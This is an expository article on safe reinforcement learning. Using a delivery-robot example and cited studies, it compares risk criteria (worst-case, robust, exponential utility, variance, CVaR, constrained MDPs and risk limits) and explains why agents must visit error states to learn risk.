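# Safe reinforcement learning when the risks must be learned by exploring

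## Background: rewards, risk and the circular problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a control program, learns by trial and error rather than by being shown the correct actions. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Bad moves are harmless in a video game, where the agent only loses points, but in a factory or a hospital, some of the actions an untrained agent tries will break equipment or hurt people.

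Safe reinforcement learning deals with such tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected reward where it is also important to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Many safe reinforcement learning methods change what the agent optimises, so that harmful outcomes count against a course of action or rule it out. Most of these methods depend on knowing how likely harm is, which an agent ordinarily learns by trying the actions. How serious this difficulty is depends on exactly what the agent must know and when.

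### Decisions, rewards and exploration

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, each giving the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

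A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Because chance affects every step, the same policy can produce a high return on one run and a low one on the next. Designers therefore usually look for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible runs. The criterion is the quantity the designer uses to rank policies, in this case expected return, together with any constraints the designer attaches to it.

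A designer who knew every transition probability could in principle compute the best policy before the agent moved. In most applications nobody knows these probabilities, so the agent has to explore, which means taking actions with uncertain results in order to learn about them. One common method, ε-greedy, has the agent pick a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise the action that looks best so far. Another, R-max, treats unfamiliar actions as if they gave the highest possible reward, which leads the agent to try them. Neither method distinguishes an unfamiliar action that wastes a minute from one that wrecks the machine. García and Fernández give the example of robot helicopters, where ε-greedy exploration can cause constant crashes.

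### A robot with two routes

In the example used below, a robot makes repeated deliveries across a building and chooses between two routes on each trip. The long route earns a reward of 6, and the robot never falls on it. The short route earns 10 if the robot arrives and 0 if it falls. The robot falls on the short route with probability $p$, which neither the robot nor its designer knows. The designer accepts a probability of falling of at most 0.01 for the route taken on each trip, so the robot cannot make up for a dangerous trip with several safe ones.

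If $p$ is 0.005, the short route is within the limit, and the robot should take it because the expected reward is 9.95, compared with 6. If $p$ is 0.03, the short route exceeds the limit.

Expected return alone does not distinguish the two cases. The short route has the higher expected reward whenever $10(1-p) > 6$, or $p < 0.4$. A robot that maximized only expected reward would keep taking the short route even if it fell on every third trip.

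Subtracting a penalty for each fall can enforce the designer's limit, but the penalty needed depends on the other rewards. Suppose the penalty is 390 points. The short route then has an expected reward of $10 - 400p$, which exceeds the long route's 6 exactly when $p$ is below 0.01, the designer's limit. If the long route became slower and earned 2 instead of 6, the short route would have the higher expected reward for any $p$ below 0.02, twice the permitted risk. Because a penalty only sets how falls trade off against deliveries, a designer who has been asked to keep the probability of a fall under one in a hundred needs a way to state and check that limit directly.

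### Error states and risk

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) defines risk using error states, which are states that are undesirable or dangerous to enter, such as a crash. An error state ends the episode (one run of the task, here one trip). The risk of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$, written $\rho^\pi(s)$, is the probability that an agent starting in $s$ and following $\pi$ reaches an error state. The designer then looks for a policy with a good return whose risk stays below a chosen limit, $\omega$. In the example, $\omega$ is 0.01 and the only error state is "fallen".

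Geibel and Wysotzki also showed that risk can take the same mathematical form as return, which is what makes it learnable by the same methods. Give the agent a second signal, separate from reward, that equals 1 when it enters an error state and 0 at every other step. Signals of this kind go by the name of cost. Since an error ends the episode, the costs of one episode add up to either 0 or 1, and the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is simply the probability that it is 1. So

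$$\rho^\pi(s) = E^\pi\left(\bar r_0 + \bar r_1 + \bar r_2 + \dots\right)$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the cost at step $i$ and $E^\pi$ is the expectation when the agent follows $\pi$. The sum has no discount factor. With one, a crash far in the future would count for less than 1 and the total would understate the true probability. The whole task is then a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises return while an expected cost stays under a bound.

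To choose between actions, the agent needs the risk of a state-action pair, which is the probability of ending in an error state after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\rho^\pi(s')$$

The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it might lead to, weighted by the chance of reaching each one. An error state has risk 1 and a safe end to the episode has risk 0. The robot's short route leads to "fallen" with probability $p$ and to "delivered" otherwise, so its risk is $p$. The long route has risk 0.

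In longer tasks, much of an action's risk comes from the second factor in the sum. A step towards the top of a staircase harms nobody, but its risk may be high under a policy that turns carelessly on landings and low under one that does not. Because an action's risk also depends on the behaviour that follows it, an estimate made under one policy may be wrong for another. Both factors depend on the transition probabilities.

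### Changing the criterion, or changing the exploration

García and Fernández sort safe reinforcement learning methods into two families. Methods in the first change the criterion. They may rank policies by their worst outcome, subtract a measure of risk from the return, or maximise return subject to a constraint, as the robot's designer does. Methods in the second keep the criterion but change how the agent explores. They either use outside knowledge (starting values, recorded demonstrations or a teacher's advice) or use a measure of risk to guide what the agent tries.

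A method from the first family would have the robot maximise reward among routes whose estimated risk is at most 0.01. A method from the second might let the robot maximise reward alone, but have a technician walk alongside it for the first few weeks and stop it where the floor is wet.

García and Fernández acknowledge that the families overlap. Changing an agent's criterion also changes how it explores, because it comes to prefer different actions. They add that constrained criteria could arguably belong to the second family, because the agent still maximises the return and only the set of permitted policies has shrunk. The classification is still useful for someone choosing a method, because the families protect the agent at different times. A new criterion starts to protect the agent once it has decent estimates to use, whereas advice from a technician can protect it on the first trip.

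### The circular problem

In the first family, the robot must know the risk of the short route to apply the limit of 0.01, but that risk depends on a transition probability it hasn't been given. It can estimate the probability from its own trips, but the cost signal stays at zero until the robot falls, so a record without falls gives an estimated frequency of zero whether $p$ is 0.005 or 0.03. The risk appears in the data through falls, which the limit was meant to prevent. García and Fernández note that in Geibel and Wysotzki's method, an agent that learns its risk function from experience has to visit error states repeatedly before it can avoid them.

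If the true value of $p$ is 0.03, every trip by the short route breaks the limit, even when the agent doesn't fall. Exposure, the number of times an agent takes an unsafe action while learning, should therefore be counted separately from harm. A hundred such trips are a hundred exposures and, on average, three falls.

Caution does not solve the problem either. Suppose the robot starts from a pessimistic guess, say that $p$ is 0.05, and obeys the limit from the start. It never takes the short route, so it never collects any evidence about it, and the guess never changes. If $p$ is really 0.005, the robot gives up 3.95 points of expected reward on every trip. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for shields, which are filters that block any action whose computed risk is too high.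 A shield that is too conservative can stop exploration altogether, and the designer then never gets the data needed to relax it.

Brorholt and colleagues argue that learning a model of the environment first and working out the risks afterwards would not solve this problem in most real applications, because the data collection itself would be unprotected. García and Fernández had raised the same objection to model-based learning eleven years earlier, noting that an agent that explores aggressively to build an accurate model can run into catastrophe in the process. The problem extends beyond the first family, because methods that steer exploration by a measure of risk must usually learn that measure too. García and Fernández say the main drawback of these methods is that they give little protection until they have learned it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more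 broadly that while a system's dynamics are uncertain, so are the consequences of any action, and in that sense every action is exploratory.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that did much to set the agenda for research on accidents in machine learning, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration among five problems and already called it arguably the most studied of them. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not touch a wet mop to an electrical socket. They observed that in practice engineers often get by with hard-coded rules, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They listed new optimization criteria as one of several other approaches, alongside demonstrations,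 simulation and human oversight.

García and Fernández claim that in high-risk environments an agent cannot completely avoid undesirable states without some knowledge from outside its own interaction with the environment, because an agent exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. As stated, this argument applies to an agent that treats each state as unrelated to every other. A robot that stumbles often before it falls could learn something about falling from its stumbles, but it would have to know or assume that the two are related, and it would need a source for that assumption. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point by asking whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. Seeing which is safer requires some prior knowledge, though very little.

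The claim seems right for an agent that starts with no prior knowledge, but few agents do. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how probable they are. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) starts from states already known to be safe and confines learning almost entirely to them.

### A safe result and a safe education

The circular problem arises only if falls during training count. Often they do not, because the designer may only want the policy used after training to respect the limit. If the robot can practise on a padded copy of the corridor, or in a good simulation, it can fall as often as needed to estimate $p$ fairly accurately, and the designer can then apply the limit to that estimate.

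Most work on new criteria has aimed to produce a policy that is safe at the end of training. García and Fernández observe that this is mostly the aim of the methods they review under worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria, so the designers worry little about random exploration during training. Fraunhofer, the German applied-research organisation, similarly warns in its overview that methods that build safety into the optimisation do not necessarily enforce it during training, and often assume that the agent will enter unsafe states first. A claim that such a method "satisfies the constraint" may therefore apply only to the final policy.

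The other aim is safe learning, where the limit holds from the first trip onwards. This is the aim that the circularity undermines. Achieving either aim doesn't guarantee the other. A robot that always takes the long route learns in perfect safety but, if $p$ is 0.005, ends up with a poor policy. A robot that falls three hundred times on the padded floor may end up with an excellent one. Brorholt and colleagues therefore test separately whether their shield leads to a safe and rewarding policy after training and whether it keeps the agent safe during training.

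In practice the two aims can overlap. García and Fernández warn that heavy optimisation in simulation tends to exploit whatever the simulator leaves out. A robot trained on a simulated floor where $p$ is 0.005 may therefore face a real floor where it is 0.03, and finding that out takes real trips. Some errors end the training as well as the episode. A helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, and a laboratory with one helicopter cannot visit the error state repeatedly. An agent that keeps learning after its release has no separate period after training in which to be safe, because it is still learning from falls while in service.

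## Choosing a safety criterion and listing what it must know

Limiting the probability of falling is only one way to make a robot careful. The alternatives differ in what the designer or the agent must know to rank two policies. If the delivery robot would take the same route under some criterion whether $p$ is 0.005 or 0.03, it can apply that criterion without knowing which value is true. Otherwise, somebody has to find out. Under expected return, the robot takes the short route at both values, so the designer needs to know little to use this criterion, but it gives little protection.

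### Judging a policy by its worst outcome

The most cautious option is to rank each policy by the lowest return it could possibly produce:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w\in\Omega^\pi} R(w)$$

Here $\Omega^\pi$ is the set of all trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that can occur under policy $\pi$, and $R(w)$ is the return along trajectory $w$. Heger (1994) proposed this minimax criterion for reinforcement learning in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that expected values can be a treacherous basis for decisions.

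García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with two policies. The first has an expected return of $311+2\gamma$ and the second $310+2\gamma$, so an agent that maximises expected return picks the first. But the first policy's worst-case return is $44+2\gamma$, while the second's is $310+2\gamma$. Choosing the second policy lowers the expected return by 1 and raises the worst-case return by 266.

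The worst outcome on the robot's short route is a fall, worth 0, and the worst on its long route is a delivery worth 6. The robot therefore takes the long route whenever $p$ is above zero, regardless of its exact value.

Heger also gave a learning rule for this criterion, called $\hat Q$-learning:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat Q(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\Big)$$

After each step, the agent keeps the smaller of two values: its stored value for the action and a new estimate, which is the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Stored values can only go down, so they have to start high. The robot's value for the short route settles at 10 after its first delivery, drops to 0 at its first fall and never rises again.

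This criterion has a drawback: it gives a one-in-a-billion accident as much weight as a daily one. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested $\hat Q$-learning in 2003 in a cliff world, where an agent has to walk near a drop and its movements are partly random. When the agent always took the action that looked best, Gaskett found that the method was so pessimistic it could do more harm than good. The agent learned to jump off the cliff from its starting square, because any walk along the edge might end in a fall and jumping at once avoided the penalty for the steps before it. The delivery robot would have a similar problem if the long route carried even a tiny chance of a fall. Both routes would then have a worst case of 0, so the robot would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

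Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive, and several people have tried to soften it. Gaskett's version blends the values of the best and worst next actions. With equal weights, the agent was about as pessimistic as before, although it sometimes reached the goal. Heger suggested ignoring returns whose probability is below some level $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the robot may ignore falls if $p$ is 0.005 and takes the short route, but it must count them if $p$ is 0.03. Heger's change is sensible, but it means the robot again needs to know $p$.

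### Judging a policy by its worst model

A designer may be less worried about bad luck than about having the wrong probabilities. A robust Markov decision process ranks policies by their expected return under the least favourable model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} E^{\pi,P}(R)$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ contains all the transition probabilities that the designer considers plausible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes how to build one from records of past transitions. The designer estimates each probability and includes every value within a margin of the estimate that depends on the number of observations.

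This protects the agent against a wrong estimate of its average return, but does not necessarily protect it from harm. Suppose the records show only that $p$ lies between 0 and 0.1. The lowest plausible expected reward on the short route is 9, which is still more than the long route's 6, so the robot takes the short route. It would switch only if the set included values of $p$ above 0.4. To limit falls, the designer has to apply the same worst-case calculation to the risk instead of the return, and require the highest plausible $p$ to be at most 0.01. Methods that plan with confidence bounds, which are limits that contain the true value with a stated probability, do this.

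The guarantee holds only if the true model is in the set. A designer with no data would have to allow any $p$ from 0 to 1, so the robot would again avoid the short route because it might fall there every time.

Robust problems can also be very hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that researchers therefore usually assume rectangularity, meaning that the set splits into separate parts, one for each state or each state-action pair, and the worst case can combine them freely. This assumption makes computation feasible but adds some pessimism. A steady wind that slows a drone on its way out will speed it up on its way back, but a rectangular set would allow a headwind in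 both directions.

Without rectangularity, the best policy may learn from past outcomes. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The best policy that ignores the past chooses by coin toss every time. A policy with a memory tosses the coin once, then uses the outcome to choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the guaranteed return from about 2.4 to 4.3. The agent can recover from one mistake in this example because it always returns to its starting state, but if the bad state were a crash, it could never use what it had learned.

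### Exponential utility and variance

Several criteria have an adjustable setting for caution. Howard and Matheson applied one of the oldest to Markov decision processes in 1972. It goes by the names of exponential utility and the entropic risk measure:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log E^\pi\!\left(e^{\beta R}\right)$$

When $\beta$ is negative, $e^{\beta R}$ is largest on the runs with the lowest returns, so bad runs weigh more than good ones. As $\beta$ approaches 0 the criterion approaches expected return, and as $\beta$ goes to minus infinity it approaches the worst case. For small values of $\beta$ it is close to

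$$E^\pi(R) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}^\pi(R)$$

where the variance, Var, measures how widely returns spread around their average.

The literature uses the sign of $\beta$ inconsistently. García and Fernández first state that positive values mean risk aversion and then, on the same page, that negative values do. For an agent that maximises return with the formula above, negative values mean risk aversion, because the approximation then subtracts variance. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) follows this convention. In *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), positive values mean risk aversion, because the exponent has a minus sign. Anyone who copies a value of $\beta$ from a paper should check the sign in the exponent and whether the paper uses returns or costs.

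With $\beta$ at −0.75, the short route scores 6.9 if $p$ is 0.005 and 4.7 if $p$ is 0.03, against 6 for the long route, so the robot takes the short route in the first case and the long route in the second, as its designer wants. But it is hard to know in advance that −0.75 is the right setting. At −0.5 the robot would take the short route for $p$ up to about 0.043, and at −1 only up to about 0.0024. The right setting also depends on the units of reward, since doubling every reward affects the robot's choice in the same way as doubling $\beta$. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) adds that the values can grow exponentially with the parameter, which causes numerical trouble even in moderately sized problems.

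Most work on exponential utility assumes that the transition probabilities are known. Mihatsch and Neuneier complained that there was no obvious way to learn under this criterion without a model. García and Fernández name Borkar's variant of Q-learning as a notable exception, but it has to get the same information from experience, so the robot must still fall often enough to learn how much weight to give falls.

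A designer can also subtract the variance directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\ E^\pi(R) - \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}^\pi(R)$$

The variance of the short route's reward is $100p(1-p)$. With $\kappa = 4$, the route scores about 8.0 when $p$ is 0.005 and −1.9 when $p$ is 0.03, so the robot again chooses as its designer wants.

Variance is nevertheless a poor measure of danger. It penalises a policy as much for unexpectedly good results as for bad ones, and García and Fernández warn that it can understate rare but severe events. They also report that optimising this criterion is NP-hard in general and can produce counterintuitive policies. For example, with $\kappa$ at 4, a robot choosing only between a route on which it always falls and one on which it falls half the time would choose the certain fall. That route scores 0 because its outcome has no variance, while the other scores −95.

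The criterion makes more sense where variability itself is the problem. According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, engineers in manufacturing and process control still prefer it because they can relate its single parameter to the variability of their process.

### The average of the worst returns

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of returns. The formal definition starts from value at risk, the return at a given position when all possible returns are in order from worst to best:

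$$\mathrm{VaR}_u(R)=\inf\{x : \Pr(R\le x)\ge u\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du$$

The worst 5% of the robot's trips by the short route include more falls as $p$ rises. If $p$ is 0.005, a tenth of these trips end in falls and the rest in deliveries, so the mean is 9. If $p$ is 0.03, three fifths end in falls and the mean is 4. The long route gives 6 in either case, so the robot should take the short route when $p$ is 0.005 and the long route when it is 0.03.

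CVaR addresses two of the faults described so far. It does not penalize a policy for unusually good returns, and it gives a very rare accident some weight without letting it determine the whole evaluation. Marthe and colleagues write that practitioners often prefer CVaR and value at risk to exponential utility because they are easier to interpret.

The amount of risk that CVaR permits still depends on the rewards. With a 5% share, the robot switches to the long route when $p$ passes 0.02, twice the designer's limit. If the long route earned 2 instead of 6, the switch would come at 0.04. A designer who wants the switch at 0.01 has to use the worst 2.5% and recalculate that share whenever the rewards change.

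Grand-Clément gives another way to compute CVaR, as the lowest expected return over all models in which no outcome is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as in the original model. For the worst 5%, the factor is 20. A fall probability of 0.005 becomes 0.1, which gives an expected reward of 9, and 0.03 becomes 0.6, which gives 4. But if the robot has never fallen and estimates $p$ as 0, twenty times its estimate is also 0. CVaR therefore depends on the estimated probabilities and can't account for dangers missing from the model. The same holds for exponential utility, which Grand-Clément also expresses as a worst case over probabilities, with a penalty for moving away from the original ones.

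Concentrating on a smaller share of outcomes makes this dependence worse. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) applies CVaR at extreme levels because it addresses catastrophes. The designer then needs information about the outcomes that appear least often in the data.

CVaR is also hard to optimise in tasks with many steps. Marthe and colleagues explain that the best policy usually depends on the reward collected so far as well as the current state, so the agent has more to track and the computation soon becomes too large. A common shortcut reapplies CVaR at every step, but this optimises a different quantity. Suppose the robot slips with probability 0.05, and a slip turns into a fall with probability 0.05. The overall probability of a fall is 0.0025, and the mean of the worst 5% of trips is 9.5. The step-by-step version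 first takes the worst 5% of outcomes after a slip, which are all falls, so a slip scores 0. It then takes the worst 5% of outcomes at the earlier step, which are all slips, so the whole route scores 0, as if a fall were certain.

Exponential utility avoids this problem because, much like expected return, it can be computed backwards from the end of the task. Marthe and colleagues compute the best exponential-utility policies for the whole range of $\beta$, then choose among them to approximate the best policy for CVaR or for the probability that the return falls below a chosen threshold. This saves computation, but their method assumes the transition probabilities are known.

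### Constraints on expected cost

Much current research leaves the return alone and puts safety into a separate constraint. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the constrained Markov decision process as the field's prevalent formalism in recent years. The agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ E^\pi\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad E^\pi\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big)\le d$$

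where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the bound. A task may have several costs, such as damage and energy use, each with its own bound.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this formulation to the fact that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return. An agent can therefore combine the two into a single reward, $r-\lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is a price on cost. So-called Lagrangian methods adjust the price during learning:

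$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected cost of the current policy and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the bound and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. The designer doesn't have to guess a penalty, but the multiplier rises only after the agent has estimated that its policy costs too much, and the agent usually gets that estimate by following the policy. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe a solution by linear programming, which involves no trial and error but needs all the transition probabilities.

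A limit on average risk can also allow dangerous choices. Suppose the robot may fall on at most 0.01 of its trips on average, and $p$ is 0.03. The best policy takes the short route on one trip in three, chosen at random. Its average risk is 0.01 and its expected reward is about 7.2, compared with 6 for always taking the long route. But on those short trips the robot runs three times the risk that its designer was willing to accept for any single trip. Such policies are a normal result of the method. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy may have to choose between actions at random to meet its bounds exactly.

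This constraint also discounts costs, which the definition of risk does not. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a crash.

Wachi and colleagues count seven common ways of writing the constraint. The agent may have to limit its expected total cost, its expected number of visits to unsafe states, its expected cost at each step, or the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Stricter versions require the total cost or the cost of every step to stay within the limit with probability 1.

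The choice of criterion affects which safety guarantees are possible while an agent is still learning. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by interaction under a bound on expected total cost. Only one has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training. Five others are guaranteed to be safe only after training converges, and the remaining twelve, including many of the best known, have neither guarantee. Of the eight algorithms they list for a fixed limit at every step, seven have a guarantee during training. These guarantees depend on further assumptions about the environment, such as that some states are already known to be safe.

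### Limits on the probability of harm

The designer's original rule limits the risk directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\ E^\pi(R) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho^\pi(s_0)\le\omega$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. With $\omega$ at 0.01, the short route becomes unacceptable once $p$ passes 0.01, whatever either route earns, which is the main advantage over a penalty or CVaR.

The formula still permits the policy that takes the short route on every third trip, because its overall probability of a fall is 0.01. The designer can rule out this policy by applying the limit to each route the robot may choose, $\rho^\pi(s_0,a)\le\omega$, or by allowing only policies that never choose at random. Geibel and Wysotzki take the second approach, with an algorithm that learns the risk from experience.

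A limit on the risk of every action in every state would be stricter still, but may be impossible to meet in a longer task. For example, a robot that has begun to slip may have no action with a risk below 0.01. The limit also treats all errors alike, so a scratched casing counts as much as a destroyed robot unless the designer defines separate error states with separate limits.

Wachi and colleagues use the term "joint chance constraint" for a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and say that it is quite hard to solve directly. Researchers often replace the probability with the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is easier to compute and never smaller. The two quantities are equal if entering an unsafe state ends the episode, but otherwise the replacement can be far too strict. Suppose the limit is 0.01, and a robot has a 0.005 probability of straying into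 a forbidden area, where it then stays for ten steps. Each step counts as a visit, so the expected number of visits is 0.05, five times the limit, although the probability of straying is only half the limit.

### Do all these criteria need probabilities?

The worst-case criterion requires a list of possible outcomes and their returns, which a designer can often write without any data. For example, a designer who knows that robots fall on wet floors can list "fallen" as a possible outcome of the short route, and the robot will avoid that route from the first trip.

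A robot without such a list has to discover the outcome itself. Under $\hat Q$-learning, it treats the short route as safe until it falls, so the circular problem remains. No number of safe trips can prove that falling is impossible. The robot does learn faster than an agent with a risk limit, because it needs only one fall to learn that falling is possible, while estimating how often falls happen takes many trips.

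Some constraints need even less. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a maximum torque for a robot's motors and a maximum dose of a drug. The agent chooses the torque or dose itself, so it can check the limit before it acts. Their medical example also includes a bound on the probability that the patient dies, which the agent can't check from the dose alone. Setting the maximum dose still required evidence that larger doses were dangerous, and the agent can avoid dangerous trials here because somebody else has already gathered that evidence.

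The other criteria depend on probabilities, though seldom on their exact values. To maximise expected return, the robot only has to know whether $p$ is below 0.4, and it can usually learn this from a few dozen trips if the true value is 0.005 or 0.03. To respect its designer's limit, it has to know whether $p$ is below 0.01. Safety criteria are demanding because they depend on differences between small probabilities, and an agent sees few of the events it needs to tell those probabilities apart.

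The table applies each criterion to the robot, using the settings from the examples.

| Criterion | Route if $p$ = 0.005 | Route if $p$ = 0.03 | What the designer or agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Short | Short | The average return of each policy |
| Worst outcome | Long | Long | Which outcomes are possible, and the return of each |
| Worst model, with $p$ between 0 and 0.1 | Short | Short | A set of models that contains the true one |
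| Exponential utility, $\beta$ = −0.75 | Short | Long | The distribution of returns, above all the low ones |
| Return minus variance, $\kappa$ = 4 | Short | Long | The mean and variance of the return |
| CVaR, worst 5% | Short | Long | The size and probability of the worst returns |
| Expected cost, at most 0.01 falls per trip on average | Short | Short on one trip in three | The expected cost of each policy |
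| Risk limit of 0.01 on each route | Short | Long | The probability that each route ends in an error state |
| No falls permitted at all | Long | Long | Which actions could lead to a fall |

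## Learning the risk by visiting error states

The most direct way to find out how often an action ends in harm is to let the agent try it and count the failures. The delivery robot would take the short route, sometimes fall, and learn $p$ from how often it fell. A designer who can accept those falls, because they do little damage or happen only in a simulator, can use a fairly simple algorithm.

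### Two tables and a weight

Because risk is an expected total of costs (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), the agent in Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm can learn it in the same way as it learns expected return. The agent keeps two tables. $Q(s,a)$ holds its estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho(s,a)$ holds its estimate of the risk. After each step it updates both:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\big)$$

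$$\rho(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\rho(s,a) + \eta\,\big(\bar r + \rho(s',a^*)\big)$$

$r$ is the reward, $\bar r$ the cost, $s'$ the next state and $a^*$ the action that currently looks best there. The learning rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one observation moves a stored value. With $\eta$ at 0.1, the robot's first fall raises its risk estimate for the short route from 0 to 0.1, and each later safe delivery lowers the estimate by 10%. In longer tasks, an estimate also rises when the agent moves into a state it already rates as risky, but that rating came from earlier failures.

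The agent prefers actions with a high value of

$$\xi\,Q(s,a) - \rho(s,a)$$

where $\xi$ is the weight on return. Learning starts with $\xi$ at 0, so the agent ignores return and looks for the policy with the lowest risk. If even that policy exceeds the risk limit $\omega$, the designer learns that the limit is probably out of reach. Otherwise the algorithm raises $\xi$ in small steps and lets the tables settle after each one. It stops when the estimated risk passes $\omega$ in any state the designer cares about, and the last policy within the limit is the result.

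With accurate tables, the delivery robot takes the long route while $\xi$ is 0. If $p$ is 0.005, it switches to the short route when $\xi$ reaches about 0.0013. The risk is still within the limit of 0.01, so it keeps the short route however far $\xi$ rises. If $p$ is 0.03, it switches when $\xi$ reaches about 0.008, but the estimated risk then jumps to 0.03, which is over the limit, and the algorithm goes back to the long route. The robot ends up with the right route in both cases, but it has to take the short route many times to make the tables accurate. It has to do this even in the first stage, where $\xi$ is 0 and the only purpose is to find the safest policy.

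### A grid with two dangerous edges

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried the algorithm on a grid of 6 by 6 squares. The 11 squares along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is in the top right corner, and the other is diagonally next to the bottom left corner. The agent moves one square at a time, but with probability 0.21 it slips in a direction it did not choose. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. The risk limit is 0.13 for every starting square.

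The minimum-risk policy keeps all 25 other squares below the limit. Its average value is 0.442, partly because it sends the agent from some central squares to the more distant goal. The policy with the highest return has a value of 0.46, about 4% more, but it raises the risk above 0.13 on two squares next to the edges. The algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$, with a policy that takes some of the shorter paths and still keeps all 25 squares within the limit. Heger's worst-case criterion could not have distinguished between these policies, since every policy has the same worst outcome.

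The weight is closely related to an ordinary penalty. Dividing $\xi Q - \rho$ by $\xi$ doesn't change which action scores highest, and it gives

$$Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{\xi}\,\rho(s,a)$$

If return and risk have the same discount factor, this is the value the agent would learn from a single reward signal that adds $-1/\xi$ for entering an error state. At $\xi = 0.64$ the added reward is about −1.56, so one error cancels a little more than one and a half goals. The penalty of 390 points that suited the delivery robot corresponds to a $\xi$ of about 0.0026. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm can therefore be seen as a search for the right penalty. It adds a separate risk table, which lets the designer compare the risk under each candidate penalty with the limit instead of guessing.

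True risk is not discounted, and when risk and reward have different discount factors, the algorithm may keep switching between policies. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with a discounted risk, which prevents this in a finite task but understates distant dangers. They therefore recommend keeping a second, undiscounted estimate to check against the risk limit. On the grid, the discounted and undiscounted versions produced the same policy.

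### Controlling a feed tank

Their larger experiment concerned a tank that feeds a distillation column in a chemical plant. Liquid flows in at a random rate, and at each of 16 steps the agent chooses one of 21 outflow rates. The column works best at a rate of 0.8, so the agent loses reward in proportion to the squared difference from 0.8. It is an error for the tank's level to fall below 0.25 or rise above 0.75. Because the level is continuous, they used neural networks instead of tables.

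Li and colleagues solved the same problem analytically in 2002, using the known equations of the tank and assuming that the inflow follows a normal distribution. With a risk limit of 0.2, their solution had a total squared deviation of 0.0123, compared with 0.0076 for the learned controller. With a limit of 0.1, the figures were 0.0484 and 0.020. Part of this advantage arises because the learned controller uses the tank level at every step, while the analytical solution fixes all 16 outflows in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki also trained an agent to produce a fixed schedule. Its deviation was lower than the analytical solution's at the looser limit (0.0104) but higher at the stricter one (0.0622).

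They also ran Mihatsch and Neuneier's risk-sensitive method on the tank. At every caution setting, its policy was a constant outflow of 0.8. That policy gets a perfect return on every run, so a method that measures risk by the spread of returns detects none, even though the tank may overflow or run low.

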